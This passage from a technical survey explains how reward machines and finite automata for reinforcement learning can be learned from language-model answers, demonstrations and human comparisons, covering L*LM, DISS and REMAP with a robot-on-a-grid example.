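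Matching a reference is a much stronger test, and software can check whether two formulas are equivalent. But the reference records one person's reading of the sentence. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in the benchmark that appear with conflicting references, so no translator can match them all. On nl2spec's 36 difficult sentences, Andresel and colleagues' system scored 50% when only the expert's reading counted and 64% when other plausible readings counted too. (These figures exclude examples that overlapped with the test.)

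The third sense is the one that matters to the user. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines accuracy this way, as the probability that the output is equivalent to the formula the user intended. For example, a user who thinks that a wet recharge merely doesn't count would accept [water, recharge, dryer, recharge], but the formula above rejects it. The formula could match a benchmark's reference and still be wrong for this user. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) argues that a reliable system has to distinguish such ambiguity in the request from mistakes in translating it. A better translator can make fewer mistakes, but it still needs the user to say which meaning they intended.

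Drafting the formula several times and looking for disagreement catches only some errors. Wang and colleagues sampled five translations of each sentence into signal temporal logic, a related language that can express time limits and numerical measurements. The translations were wrong 78% of the time when they disagreed and 37.5% of the time when they agreed.

In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed rules translate the formula back into English for the user to approve. The user can then check it against what they meant, but has to notice the difference between, say, "a dryer eventually" and "a dryer before recharging".

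### Typical errors and traces that expose them

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed their checks. In 41, an operator applied to too much or too little of the formula. In 28, the model had confused "until" with a similar operator, most often "weak until" (W), which doesn't require the awaited event to happen. Another 17 had wrong, missing or invented propositions. In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment, the most common error was leaving out part of the requirement.

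Each formula in the following table contains one such mistake in the robot's rules. The trace shown with it satisfies either that formula or the correct one, but not both.

| Mistake | Drafted formula | Trace | Draft's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer "until" covers too little | ¬lava ∧ ((water → (¬recharge U dryer)) U recharge) | [dryer, lava, recharge] | accept |
| "Eventually dry" for "dry before recharging" | (¬lava ∧ (water → F dryer)) U recharge | [water, recharge, dryer] | accept |
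| "Immediately dry" for "dry before recharging" | (¬lava ∧ (water → X dryer)) U recharge | [water, water, dryer, recharge] | reject |
| Drying rule left out | ¬lava U recharge | [water, recharge] | accept |
| Condition reversed | (¬lava ∧ (dryer → F recharge)) U recharge | [water, recharge] | accept |
| "Weak until" for "until" | (¬lava ∧ (water → (¬recharge U dryer))) W recharge | [dryer] | accept |

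In the first row, a misplaced parenthesis leaves "¬lava" outside the scope of "until". The condition then applies only to the first step, so the formula allows the robot to walk through lava later. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, found that some readers make a similar mistake, taking a condition on a single moment to apply at every moment.

The "eventually" mistake stays hidden if the environment ends every episode at the first recharge. The robot cannot visit a dryer afterwards, so the draft and the correct formula agree on every trace that can occur. If the episode continues, the robot can recharge while wet, visit a dryer later and still collect the reward.

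The reversed condition resembles an error that Newcomb and Ochoa saw repeatedly. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Many drafts made the override available when neither condition held, but didn't forbid it when either did. Only 17% of the attempts at this requirement were correct. The robot's reversed condition, "after the dryer, recharge eventually", adds nothing because the robot has to recharge anyway, so the draft is equivalent to the one that leaves out the drying rule.

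Traces over the drafted propositions can't expose every error. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often packed several conditions into one proposition. For example, a model might define the proposition "recharged after drying off" and write F recharged_after_drying. The formula looks right, but the labelling function is evaluated on one step at a time, so it can't determine whether the robot dried off earlier. The DFA should provide that memory, but the draft puts it in the proposition, which therefore can't be implemented as a labelling function.

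### What the formula leaves open about rewards

A formula sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it doesn't specify how much reward an acceptable trace deserves or whether some failures are worse than others. The robot's formula rejects both [lava] and [water, dryer], although the robot may be destroyed in the first trace and has only run out of time in the second. The formula has no counterpart to the −3 penalty for lava that made the robot avoid a risky shortcut in the earlier example. A designer could write a separate formula for each outcome and give each a different reward, but would then have to choose numbers that the user's sentence doesn't contain.

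The designer also has to decide when to give the reward. In one method that Abate and colleagues describe, the agent receives 1 when progression turns the formula into "true". This works for the formula in this section, but a rule with no end point, such as "never touch lava", can't become "true" while the robot could still touch lava later. An agent trained with this method on the earlier formula, which contains G ¬lava, would never receive a reward, even after a perfect run.

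Olivieri and colleagues combine two methods to help an agent find a reward that arrives only at the end. The first, from Toro Icarte and colleagues, is to imagine each step being taken from every machine state. The second, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. If a robot misses its target but reaches another spot, it can learn from the attempt as if that spot had been the target. Olivieri and colleagues make this possible by writing formulas with numerical conditions, such as being within a distance r of a point (x₀, y₀), so that software can replace the point with one the robot reached. In their robot-control experiments, the combination worked better than imagined steps alone.

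A designer could also reward progress directly, but the formula doesn't specify how large those rewards should be. Without potential-based shaping, a bonus for drying off would give a robot an incentive to step into water on purpose, just to dry off again.

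## L*LM: asking the language model about examples instead of for a draft

In the systems described so far, a language model writes a plan, a machine or a formula that has to be right as a whole. In L\*LM, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published in 2025 after a first version in 2024, the model only answers membership queries about single traces, such as whether the robot may go through water and then recharge. A separate program builds the smallest DFA that fits the answers, and a designer can then attach rewards to it.

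Part of the reason for this design no longer applies. In the 2024 version, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reported that asking a model for a complete DFA produced "seemingly random structure" with little relation to the task. Newer models draft propositions and whole machines that mostly match an expert's, as in the tests by Parac, Ardon and colleagues. But asking about single traces has another advantage, because their labels can come from any source and a program can therefore combine a model's answers with evidence from the user.

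### Yes, no or unsure

The prompt for the robot's task describes the four kinds of tile and gives the three rules about recharging, lava and drying. The model reasons step by step about one trace and then answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". Software restricts the final answer to these three words, much as GraFT restricts a translator to grammatical formulas. The software also stores every answer, so the model can't contradict itself later, and never asks about a trace whose label is already known.

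The researchers added an "unsure" option after noticing that the model often expressed doubt in its reasoning and then made up an answer. These made-up answers led to DFAs with features that neither the description nor the examples justified.

L\* can't leave a cell of its table empty, so the researchers' L\* variant counts "unsure" as "no". Their main method, candidate elimination, leaves the example unlabeled and asks about another.

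### Candidate elimination on the robot's task

Candidate elimination repeats three steps until it has used up a fixed number of questions:

1. A SAT solver finds two of the smallest DFAs that fit all the labels so far.
2. The program picks a distinguishing trace, which one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
3. The language model labels that trace. A "yes" or "no" rules out at least one of the two DFAs.

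The program then returns the smallest DFA that fits the labels, without any equivalence queries.

Suppose the model has already accepted [recharge] and rejected the empty trace, [lava], [water] and [lava, recharge]. No two-state DFA fits these five labels, but many three-state ones do. Three more questions rule them all out:

| Question | One candidate | Another candidate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
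| [water, recharge] | water has no effect: accept | water is as bad as lava: reject | no |
| [water, dryer, recharge] | water is as bad as lava: reject | a dryer undoes both water and lava: accept | yes |
| [lava, dryer, recharge] | a dryer undoes both water and lava: accept | the drying machine: reject | no |

After these answers, the DFA needs different states for a robot that has touched water and one that has touched lava. Neither can be the starting state or the success state, so the DFA needs at least four states, and the drying machine has exactly four. (A real run would also include questions about other moves, such as what happens after a correct recharge.)

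If the description leaves out the drying rule, the model may answer "unsure" to [water, recharge]. The program then has no label for that trace and returns the smallest DFA that fits the others, which is likely to be the lava-and-recharge machine. The preference for small machines therefore determines how the program classifies traces the model didn't label, usually in favour of fewer rules.

### How a detour reveals the missing rule

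L\*LM can recover an omitted rule from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone steering the robot. It does this with DISS (Demonstration Informed Specification Search), an earlier algorithm by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The demonstrations are unlabeled, and they may be unfinished or even fail because of the wind. DISS assumes only that the demonstrator was trying to complete the task and usually succeeds.

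DISS looks for a task that is simple and makes the demonstrations unsurprising. It measures both with a single number, the energy, which L\*LM defines for a DFA D and a demonstration ξ as

U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | π_D) + λ · size(D).

Here π_D is the policy of an agent trying to satisfy D, so the first term is large if such an agent would rarely behave as the demonstrator did. The second term penalises complicated DFAs, with weight λ. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) describes the energy as a joint description length, the number of bits needed to encode the task and the demonstrations together.

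The policy π_D makes successful paths more likely but leaves some probability for all the others. In the original DISS experiments, ignoring the wind, all paths that D accepts are equally likely, and each is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely as any path that D rejects.

Suppose a robot in the water had only 100 possible paths, 80 straight to the charger and 20 that visit a dryer first. The lava-and-recharge machine accepts all 100, so it gives the demonstrated path, which visits the dryer, a probability of 1%. The drying machine accepts only the 20 that visit the dryer, which raises that probability to 5%. The surprise falls from 6.6 bits to 4.3. The drying machine therefore has the lower energy if its extra state and moves add less than 2.3 to the second term. Surprise adds up over demonstrations, so a second detour like this one would double the reduction.

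DISS searches for a DFA without trying every possible one. For each point where the robot could have left the demonstrated path, it calculates whether leaving there should be more or less rewarding to make the demonstration less surprising. It then samples a path that leaves at one of these points, reverses the label the current DFA gives it, and looks for a small DFA that fits the new label.

When the current DFA is the lava-and-recharge machine, the calculation points most strongly to the moment when the wet robot turns away from the direct route. The direct route has the trace [water, recharge], which the machine accepts, so DISS labels it a failure. DISS has only inferred that label and it may be wrong, so every few iterations DISS returns to an earlier set of labels that gave a low energy.

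In one test, DISS started with the rules about lava and recharging, plus a single unfinished demonstration, the one with the detour. It found a probable DFA with the drying rule in fewer than six iterations.

This method requires a model of how the robot moves and a planner that can calculate π_D. It also depends on what happens in the demonstration. The wind rarely pushes the robot, and if the robot had stayed dry, its path would have satisfied both machines. Likewise, no demonstration on a map without lava can show that the robot must avoid lava.

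### DISS and the language model together

In each iteration, L\*LM passes the labels from DISS to the DFA learner, which sends its remaining questions to the language model. DISS then calculates the energy of the resulting DFA and infers another label. After a fixed number of iterations, L\*LM returns the DFA with the lowest energy.

A prompt printed in the paper contains nine traces with labels that DISS inferred from the demonstrations. Two are labeled acceptable, [recharge] and [water, dryer, recharge]. The other seven are labeled failures, including [water, recharge] and [water, lava, dryer, recharge]. All nine labels are correct under the full rules, although DISS does not use the text of the description.

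Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the combination on the robot's grid with two demonstrations, one that went directly to a charger and one with the detour. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model that is now far behind the best ones. The researchers varied four things and recorded the lowest energy found after each iteration:

| What varied | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
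| Questions to the model per iteration | 0 to 32 | With 0, no run got down to the correct DFA's energy; more questions tended to give lower energy |
| Description | all three rules, or the drying rule replaced by "unknown" | All the rules helped L\* substantially, candidate elimination only a little |
| "Unsure" | allowed or not | Allowing it clearly helped, especially with L\* |
| DFA learner | candidate elimination or L\* | Candidate elimination did as well or better; L\* often ended just above the correct DFA's energy |

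Candidate elimination changed only slightly when the full description replaced the shorter one, which is the best evidence that demonstrations can replace a missing rule. The labels from DISS apparently supplied most of what the shorter description lacked.

More surprisingly, L\*LM still needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good DFA when the prompt contained all three rules, which described the whole task in three short sentences. The first iteration has no labels from DISS, so it shows what the language model can do alone. The model must have given wrong or unhelpful answers about rules it had been given, and the demonstrations helped to correct the result.

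Such mistakes affected L\* more because it needs labels to fill in individual transitions, even where the answer hardly matters, and each extra query risks a wrong answer that adds an unnecessary state. Candidate elimination queries only traces that distinguish between the small remaining candidate DFAs.

The experiment covers one task on one grid. The paper shows energy curves but doesn't report how many runs recovered the correct DFA exactly. Low energy doesn't prove that a run found the correct DFA, because a wrong one could be smaller and explain two demonstrations just as well.

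### How often the answers are wrong

The L*LM paper also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s that are a standard benchmark for automata learning. Each prompt explained the rule and gave examples, and the models judged 30 strings per rule. The error rate ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%. For the rule that "0,1" may appear at most once, every answer was wrong.

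The paper reports that allowing "unsure" answers reduced errors by up to 10%, but its tables list the same number of wrong answers with and without the option. They also list identical counts for the two models. The robot experiment is therefore better evidence than this one that allowing "unsure" helps.

Another variant had GPT-4o write a program to label the traces. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' experiment, these programs never helped to learn an adequate DFA. One program printed in the paper accepts every trace that includes a recharge tile and no lava, so it accepts [water, recharge], which the prompt listed as a failure. When GPT-4o was also allowed to answer "unsure", it wrote a program that checked the two rules it had been given, copied in the nine labels, and returned "unsure" for anything else that passed the checks. Such a program is safer but adds almost nothing to what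 the DFA learner already has.

Programs worked much better in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026). GPT-4o misclassified 15.6% of traces when it answered directly, 6.8% when it reasoned first, and 1.3% when it wrote a program. One likely reason for the difference between the two papers is that this one's prompts described the whole target language, while the prompts for the robot programs printed in the L\*LM paper left out the drying rule.

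Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't remove all of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each number in a set of binary numbers was divisible by three. For several numbers, most of the answers were wrong, so a majority vote would have made the mistake more consistent without correcting it. Storing answers, as L\*LM does, likewise keeps them consistent but doesn't correct them.

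Their algorithm, CAPAL, tolerates such errors by comparing many labels. To decide whether two beginnings of a trace lead to the same state, it adds the same endings to both and counts how often the model's labels differ. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the labels for two beginnings that lead to the same state will still differ for a fraction 2η(1 − η) of the endings on average, or 18% at η = 0.1. CAPAL concludes that the beginnings lead to different states only if their labels differ clearly more often than this. With labels from GPT-4o's programs, it recovered 93% of the test DFAs exactly, compared with 68% for L\*.

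However, CAPAL's guarantee assumes a perfect answer to every equivalence query. In these tests, the researchers could produce counterexamples because they knew the correct DFA, but a user who had it wouldn't need the algorithm.

*CEDAR* uses CAPAL in the game Minecraft, with GPT-5.5 answering the membership queries. When the agent is learning a skill such as mining diamonds, the game provides the counterexamples, because it shows whether the agent got the diamond. It can't show whether a DFA for "sleep at night" matches what the user meant. One of the researchers therefore supplied counterexamples by hand for three such constraints:

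| Constraint | Human counterexamples | States in the final DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

Even the two-state DFA needed four corrections from a person. The paper doesn't report how many fixed a wrong answer by GPT-5.5 and how many settled something the instruction had left open. It warns that the person and the model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, in which case no counterexample will reveal the error.

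### What the answers reveal about the user

A language model's answers about traces depend on its prompt, its training and chance. If the prompt contains only a description of the task, that description is the model's only source of information about this particular user. Asking the model many questions may bring out more of what the description implies, but it can't add further information about the user.

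Suppose two people write "get to a charger without touching lava". One person's robot must dry off before charging, while the other's is waterproof and needn't. The model gets the same prompt in both cases, so apart from chance it will give the same answer about [water, recharge]. A "yes" or "no" will be wrong for one of them, and "unsure" won't settle the question for either.

The answers can still give the DFA learner new information, because the learner has no built-in knowledge of water or electricity. A language model may infer that a wet robot shouldn't recharge, and most users would probably agree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this kind of common sense a possible "double-edged sword", because it could supply rules the user forgot but mislead the learner when the real rules are unusual.

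*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models meet plausible requirements that were left out of the prompt. It tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, the figure was 22.9%. The drying rule is conditional, since it matters only if the robot gets wet.

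The guesses were also unstable. When a requirement was unstated rather than stated, whether a model met it depended more on the rest of the prompt, and large drops in performance after a model update were almost twice as common. These tasks are quite different from judging traces, and newer models may guess better. But even a model that knew what most people want would be wrong about what the owner of the waterproof robot wants.

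In L\*LM, the demonstrations can distinguish these two users, because the owner of the ordinary robot would make the detour and the owner of the waterproof one would not. Once DISS turns the detour into labels and adds them to the prompt, the model's answers can also reflect that evidence.

L\*LM could make better use of "unsure" answers. When the model answers "unsure" about [water, recharge], the program discards the question and tries another. But one small machine accepts that trace and another rejects it, and the description may not settle which is right. The program could instead ask the user about the trace, either directly or as a comparison with another trace.

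## REMAP: inferring a reward machine from comparisons

L\*LM asks a language model its questions, so the answers can't reflect differences between users who write the same description. REMAP ("Reward Machine Acquisition from Preferences") instead asks a teacher who knows the task, ideally the user. *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduced REMAP as a version of L\* that replaces membership queries with comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues presented a later version in 2025 at CAV, a conference on software verification. REMAP needs no task description, demonstrations or environment rewards.

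REMAP learns a Moore machine, an automaton that attaches an output to each state instead of each transition. Software then converts this machine into a reward machine. The value f(s) of a trace s is the output of the state where the trace ends, which is the reward for the trace's last step. When the learner shows the teacher two traces, the teacher compares their values and answers "better", "worse" or "equal".

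### A table of unknowns

Each cell of the L\* table holds a label. A comparison provides no label, so REMAP puts a variable in each cell, standing for an unknown value, and keeps a list of what the teacher has said about pairs of variables. It then works in rounds:

1. **Fill.** REMAP creates a variable for every new trace in the table and sorts the traces from worst to best. It uses quicksort, an ordinary sorting algorithm, with the teacher's answers in place of numerical comparisons. Sorting saves questions, because if s₁ is better than s₂ and s₂ is better than s₃, the learner can skip the third pair.
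2. **Unify.** If two traces are equally good, REMAP replaces their variables with a single one. The table then never contains more variables than there are possible outputs.
3. **Check.** The table must be closed and consistent, as in L\*. Two rows count as identical if they contain the same variables in the same order. If a check fails, REMAP adds a row or column and returns to the first step.
4. **Solve.** Each distinct row becomes a state. A constraint solver gives every variable a value from a known list of outputs, so that all the teacher's answers hold.
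5. **Propose.** REMAP makes an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its correct value. REMAP adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows and starts again.

In REMAP the solver only fills in the numbers, whereas in LARL-RM it searches for the whole machine. REMAP gets the states and transitions from the table, based only on which cells are equal.

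### A charger and two letters

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an alphabet of two letters, a and b, and the pattern a\*b, which means any number of a's followed by one b. This pattern can describe a simple charging task in which b is a step where the robot reaches a charger and a is any other step. The first b earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0, including later visits to the charger.

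REMAP starts with the empty trace, ε, and its two extensions, a and b. The teacher judges ε and a equal and b better than both. After unification, ε and a share the variable x, b has the variable y, and y > x. No beginning in the table has the same row as b, so the table isn't closed. REMAP adds b as a beginning, along with its extensions, ba and bb. The teacher judges both extensions equal to ε, so they get x as well.

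The table now has two distinct rows, so the machine has two states. The only possible outputs are 0 and 1, so y > x means x = 0 and y = 1. But this machine returns to its starting state after the step that follows a recharge, so the robot could leave the charger, come back and earn another 1. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample bab, whose correct value is 0.

REMAP adds ba and bab as beginnings. So far ε and ba have identical rows, but adding b to ε gives y and adding b to ba gives x. The table is therefore inconsistent, and REMAP adds b as a second column:

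| Trace so far | Value now | Value after another b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | x | y | not charged yet |
| b | y | x | just charged |
| ba | x | x | finished |
| bab | x | x | finished |

Each extension of these traces matches one of the three distinct rows, so REMAP proposes a three-state machine, which is correct. The run used two equivalence queries and 14 distinct traces. L\* builds the same table using a membership label for each of the 14 traces.

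With only two outputs, comparisons provide nearly the same information as labels. Once REMAP has determined that b is worth 1, it could ask a person to compare every new trace with b, and "equal" or "worse" would mean "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Comparisons wouldn't reduce the number of traces a person has to look at, so the argument for using them is that people find them easier to answer.

### Bounds on the number of questions

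A wrong machine has too few states, too few output values, or a wrong value for one of them. Hsiung and colleagues prove that every counterexample leads to at least one new state or settles at least one more value. Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct machine and |Σᴼ| the number of possible outputs. REMAP starts with one state and no settled values, so it makes at most

n + |Σᴼ| − 1

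equivalence queries. For the robot's drying machine, with four states and two outputs, that is five. Every machine REMAP proposes is also as small as the teacher's answers allow, so the final one has no superfluous states.

If m is the length of the longest counterexample, the number of comparisons is O(mn² ln(mn²)). This comes from sorting, which takes on the order of N ln N comparisons for N traces. The table contains at most

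N = (n + m(n + |Σᴼ| − 1)) · (1 + |Σᴵ|) · n

distinct traces, where |Σᴵ| is the number of input letters. The first factor counts beginnings: up to n from closing the table and up to m from each counterexample. The second allows for each beginning on its own and followed by each letter, and the third counts endings.

The O() expression leaves out the factor 1 + |Σᴵ|, which is reasonable if the alphabet is fixed. But a letter in a reward machine is a set of true propositions, so ten propositions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 letters, and each further proposition doubles the number. The next table assumes four states, two outputs and counterexamples of up to five steps:

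| Input letters | Number of letters | Fewest possible traces | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four colours at each step | 4 | 17 | 580 |
| Any set of four propositions | 16 | 65 | 1,972 |
| Any set of ten propositions | 1,024 | 4,097 | 118,900 |

The last column is an upper bound, and real runs can stay far below it. The bound assumes the maximum number of counterexamples, all of full length, and no overlap between the traces they produce. For the a\*b example, with three states and a counterexample of three steps, the formula gives 135, but REMAP needed 14.

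Even so, a looser or tighter bound wouldn't change the trend. REMAP has to record what every letter does in every state, so a finished table for n states contains at least 1 + n|Σᴵ| traces, the figure in the third column. With ten propositions and four states, a person would have to judge over 4,000 traces even in the best case.

The obvious remedy is to leave out letters that can't occur. In GeoGrid, the grid from RM-VLM's experiments, the agent stands on one of six objects or on none, so only seven letters are possible with either the experts' five propositions or the six that Gemma drafted. The upper bound for a four-state machine is then 928, compared with 3,828 for the experts' set and 7,540 for Gemma's if all combinations were allowed. REMAP can't determine which combinations are impossible, so someone has to list them. A language model that drafts propositions could draft this list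 too.

### Checking a machine on random traces

In the sampling version of REMAP, the teacher checks the proposed machine on random traces instead of inspecting the automaton. The researchers prove that the final machine is "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − d, it gives the wrong value for at most a share ε of the traces that the sampler produces. (This ε is a number and has nothing to do with the empty trace.) For this, the k-th check needs at least

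mₖ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)⌉

random traces. A machine that is wrong on more than a share ε of traces passes a check of mₖ traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^mₖ, which is no more than e^(−εmₖ). The formula keeps this below d/2ᵏ. Adding up d/2, d/4, d/8 and so on gives at most d, however many checks REMAP makes.

With ε and d both at 0.05, the first check needs 74 traces and the next four need 88, 102, 116 and 130, so the drying machine could require up to 510. The teacher has to know the correct value of each trace, just as in a membership query. Comparisons were supposed to spare people these questions, but the sampling version can require hundreds of them.

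The guarantee also permits mistakes that matter. Suppose the robot's first machine fails on [lava, recharge]. REMAP adds "recharge" as an ending, and the rows for water and lava are then identical, because a recharge straight after either one earns nothing. The next machine therefore treats water and lava as equally bad. It gives a wrong value only if the robot gets wet, dries off and then recharges on the last step of the trace.

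In the paper's experiments, the sampler picks letters at random and traces have an average length of five. If it sampled the robot's four colours this way, only about one trace in 240 would expose the mistake, and there would be a 69% chance that all 88 traces in the second check would miss it. REMAP would then stop with a machine that never rewards the robot for drying off and recharging. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, since an error rate of 0.4% is well below 5%. Setting ε to 0.004 would rule the machine out with high probability, but the second check would need 1,096 traces.

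A well-chosen counterexample is far more useful than a random one. If the first counterexample had been [water, recharge], REMAP would have found the correct four-state machine on its next attempt. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, presents an algorithm that learns policies for games. It replaces random checks with a directed search for deviations that the source of preferences ranks above the current policy.

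### Fourteen tasks with simulated teachers

The researchers tested REMAP on 14 tasks from two grid worlds common in research on reward machines. The four OfficeWorld tasks include delivering coffee and mail to a room and patrolling several rooms in turn. In the ten CraftWorld tasks, the agent collects materials and makes objects in a given order while avoiding hazards. The teacher was a program that had the true reward machine and always answered correctly.

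For the exact version, the program compared the two automata directly, so the proof already guaranteed success. The experiment with random checks is more informative. The researchers ran it 100 times per machine and counted a machine as recovered if it gave the right value for every trace in a large test set. The test set contained about 35,000 traces for the OfficeWorld tasks and the first four CraftWorld tasks, and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for the other six. It included both random traces and traces that follow each transition path of the true machine, so it could catch mistakes that random sampling would easily miss.

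The recovery rate approached 100% as the number of traces per check increased. The paper plots curves for each task but gives no table of rates.

The researchers also measured regret, the reward an agent loses by learning from the recovered machine instead of the true one. They trained agents 100 times on each true machine and ten times on each of the 100 recovered ones, then compared the average reward per step near the end of training. Regret fell towards zero as they used more traces per check. It is unclear from the description whether they used the true machine to score the agents trained on recovered machines. If they scored each agent with the machine it was trained on, a recovered machine that gave too much reward would show no regret.

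The measured number of comparisons C grew with the number of distinct traces N roughly as

C = 0.2114 N ln N.

If the same relation held for the robot, 580 traces would need about 780 comparisons, and 118,900 traces would need about 294,000. At ten seconds per answer, a person would take a little over two hours to finish the first set and more than 800 hours to finish the second.

In a separate test, REMAP learned classifiers for patterns such as a\*b, with machines of up to 14 states. It sometimes stopped before the teacher had confirmed every output, because the solver's guesses for the rest were correct. It still had to find all the states before it could stop with a correct machine.

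During the experiments, the researchers also found that the published reward machines for CraftWorld tasks 5 to 10 were non-deterministic, and repaired them by adding states and transitions. Gemma's six failed drafts in RM-VLM's test were malformed, some because they were non-deterministic, so experts writing reward machines by hand can make the same error as a model.

These results show that REMAP works with a perfect teacher and that the random checks usually suffice if there are enough of them. No person answered the questions, so the experiments provide no evidence on how accurately people would answer or how long they would keep going.

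### The last step or the whole trajectory

In REMAP, the teacher compares sequences by the reward for their last step, whereas people normally judge a trajectory as a whole. In the charging example, the teacher had to judge ba, where the robot charges and then takes another step, as equal to ε, where it hasn't done anything. Most people would say that ba is as good as b, since the robot is charged in both.

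If the teacher answered in this natural way throughout, REMAP would learn a two-state machine that outputs 1 at every step after the first recharge. Using that output directly as the reward would reward the robot for sitting still, a problem that a permanently satisfied formula can also cause. But the machine would still describe the task correctly, and a designer could treat its outputs as grades for the trajectory so far and reward only changes in grade. The robot would then receive 1 when it first recharges and 0 afterwards. REMAP's algorithm would work without modification, because it needs only a teacher who sorts traces into a fixed number of ranked classes.

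Another solution is to have the learner assume that people compare total rewards. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) does this with an algorithm called QUINTIC, which can handle sums, discounted sums and products of outputs. But comparing totals may not reveal whether two individual steps earned the same reward. Suppose the last step of one trace raises its total from 5 to 6, and the last step of another raises its total from 1 to 2. Both steps earned 1. If the second total had risen to 3 instead, that step would have earned 2, but every comparison among the four totals would have the same result.

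QUINTIC therefore has to guess which cells are equal, build a machine from the guess and backtrack if it fails. It learned all 25 automata in its test, with 100 runs for each variant of the algorithm. On average it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP on every automaton, and more solving time on all but the trivial ones. QUINTIC's questions are more natural for people, but people may have to answer more of them.

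### What the teacher has to supply

The teacher's answers must put all traces in a single order, with ties allowed, so the teacher cannot answer that two traces are incomparable. A user might be unable to rank a robot that ran out of time against one that recharged while wet, but REMAP still requires an answer. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) represents preferences by a preorder, which can leave pairs unranked, and learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of choosing which comparisons to request.

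The answers also have to be correct and transitive. REMAP infers the order of most pairs from other answers instead of querying them, so one mistaken "equal" can merge variables across the whole table. Even honest answers can be a problem if they distinguish more values than the outputs allow. Suppose a user prefers [recharge] to [water, dryer, recharge] because it is quicker, and prefers both to [lava]. These preferences require three different values, so the solver can't find a solution if the only outputs are 0 and 1.

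Comparisons also don't show how far apart two values are. If the possible rewards are −3, −1, 0 and 1, and the teacher ranks lava below an ordinary step and an ordinary step below a successful recharge, four assignments fit this order. Lava could be worth −3 or −1, which can determine whether the robot takes a risky shortcut. REMAP resolves this by having the teacher give the correct value with each counterexample. A user who knows only that lava is worse than running out of time can't provide that number. Someone also has to list the possible rewards before learning starts.

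A teacher could give weaker feedback by saying only that the machine's value is wrong. In QUINTIC's experiments, knowing the true value didn't consistently reduce the number of guesses, though it usually shortened solving time. But a correct value for a single trace is also useful on its own, and Shah and colleagues let the learner request such labels directly and combine them with comparisons.

REMAP takes the propositions and the labelling function as given, so its queries can never cover a difference that the propositions leave out. Adding every proposition that might matter could guard against such omissions, but each addition can double the number of letters REMAP has to try in every state.

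## Combining comparisons with accept-or-reject labels

REMAP, which learns a machine exactly from comparisons, treats "better" as proof of a higher reward, so it can fail to find a solution when a user prefers a quick success to a slow one. Shah and colleagues assume less, using a comparison only as evidence about which traces are acceptable. Their learner, which produces a DFA, can also request accept-or-reject labels through membership queries.

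### Preferences that respect membership

Let φ(x) be 1 if the correct DFA accepts trace x and 0 if it rejects x, and let x ⪯ y mean that the user finds y at least as good as x. The user's preferences respect membership if, for every pair of traces,

x ⪯ y ⟹ φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

So the user never prefers a rejected trace to an accepted one or rates the two as equal. The user may rank the accepted traces among themselves in any way, and the rejected ones too. If the user answers "incomparable", the two traces may have the same label or different ones.

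The learner isn't given φ, but it can discard every candidate DFA under which the user's answers would break this rule. If the user finds y better than x, the learner discards the candidates that accept x and reject y. If the user finds them equal, it discards the candidates that accept one and reject the other.

Suppose four candidates remain for the robot's task: the lava-and-recharge machine, the drying machine, a "no-water" machine that treats water like lava, and a "dryer-first" machine that requires a visit to a dryer before any recharge. All four reject [lava], but they disagree about three other traces:

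| Candidate | [recharge] | [water, recharge] | [water, dryer, recharge] |
|---|---|---|---|
| lava-and-recharge | accept | accept | accept |
| drying | accept | reject | accept |
| no-water | accept | reject | reject |
| dryer-first | reject | reject | accept |

The next table shows which candidates each answer rules out:

| Comparison | First is better | Equal | Second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
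| [recharge] or [water, recharge] | none | drying, no-water | drying, no-water |
| [recharge] or [water, dryer, recharge] | dryer-first | no-water, dryer-first | no-water |
| [lava] or [water, recharge] | lava-and-recharge | lava-and-recharge | none |

A user who wants the drying rule would probably say that [recharge] is better than [water, recharge]. This answer doesn't rule out the lava-and-recharge machine, or any other candidate, because the user can prefer one success to another and that machine accepts both traces. A "reject" label for [water, recharge] would rule that machine out. So would rating [water, recharge] as equal to [lava], because every candidate rejects [lava]. But a user who thinks that a wet recharge is bad and lava is worse would rate [water, recharge] above [lava], which rules out nothing.

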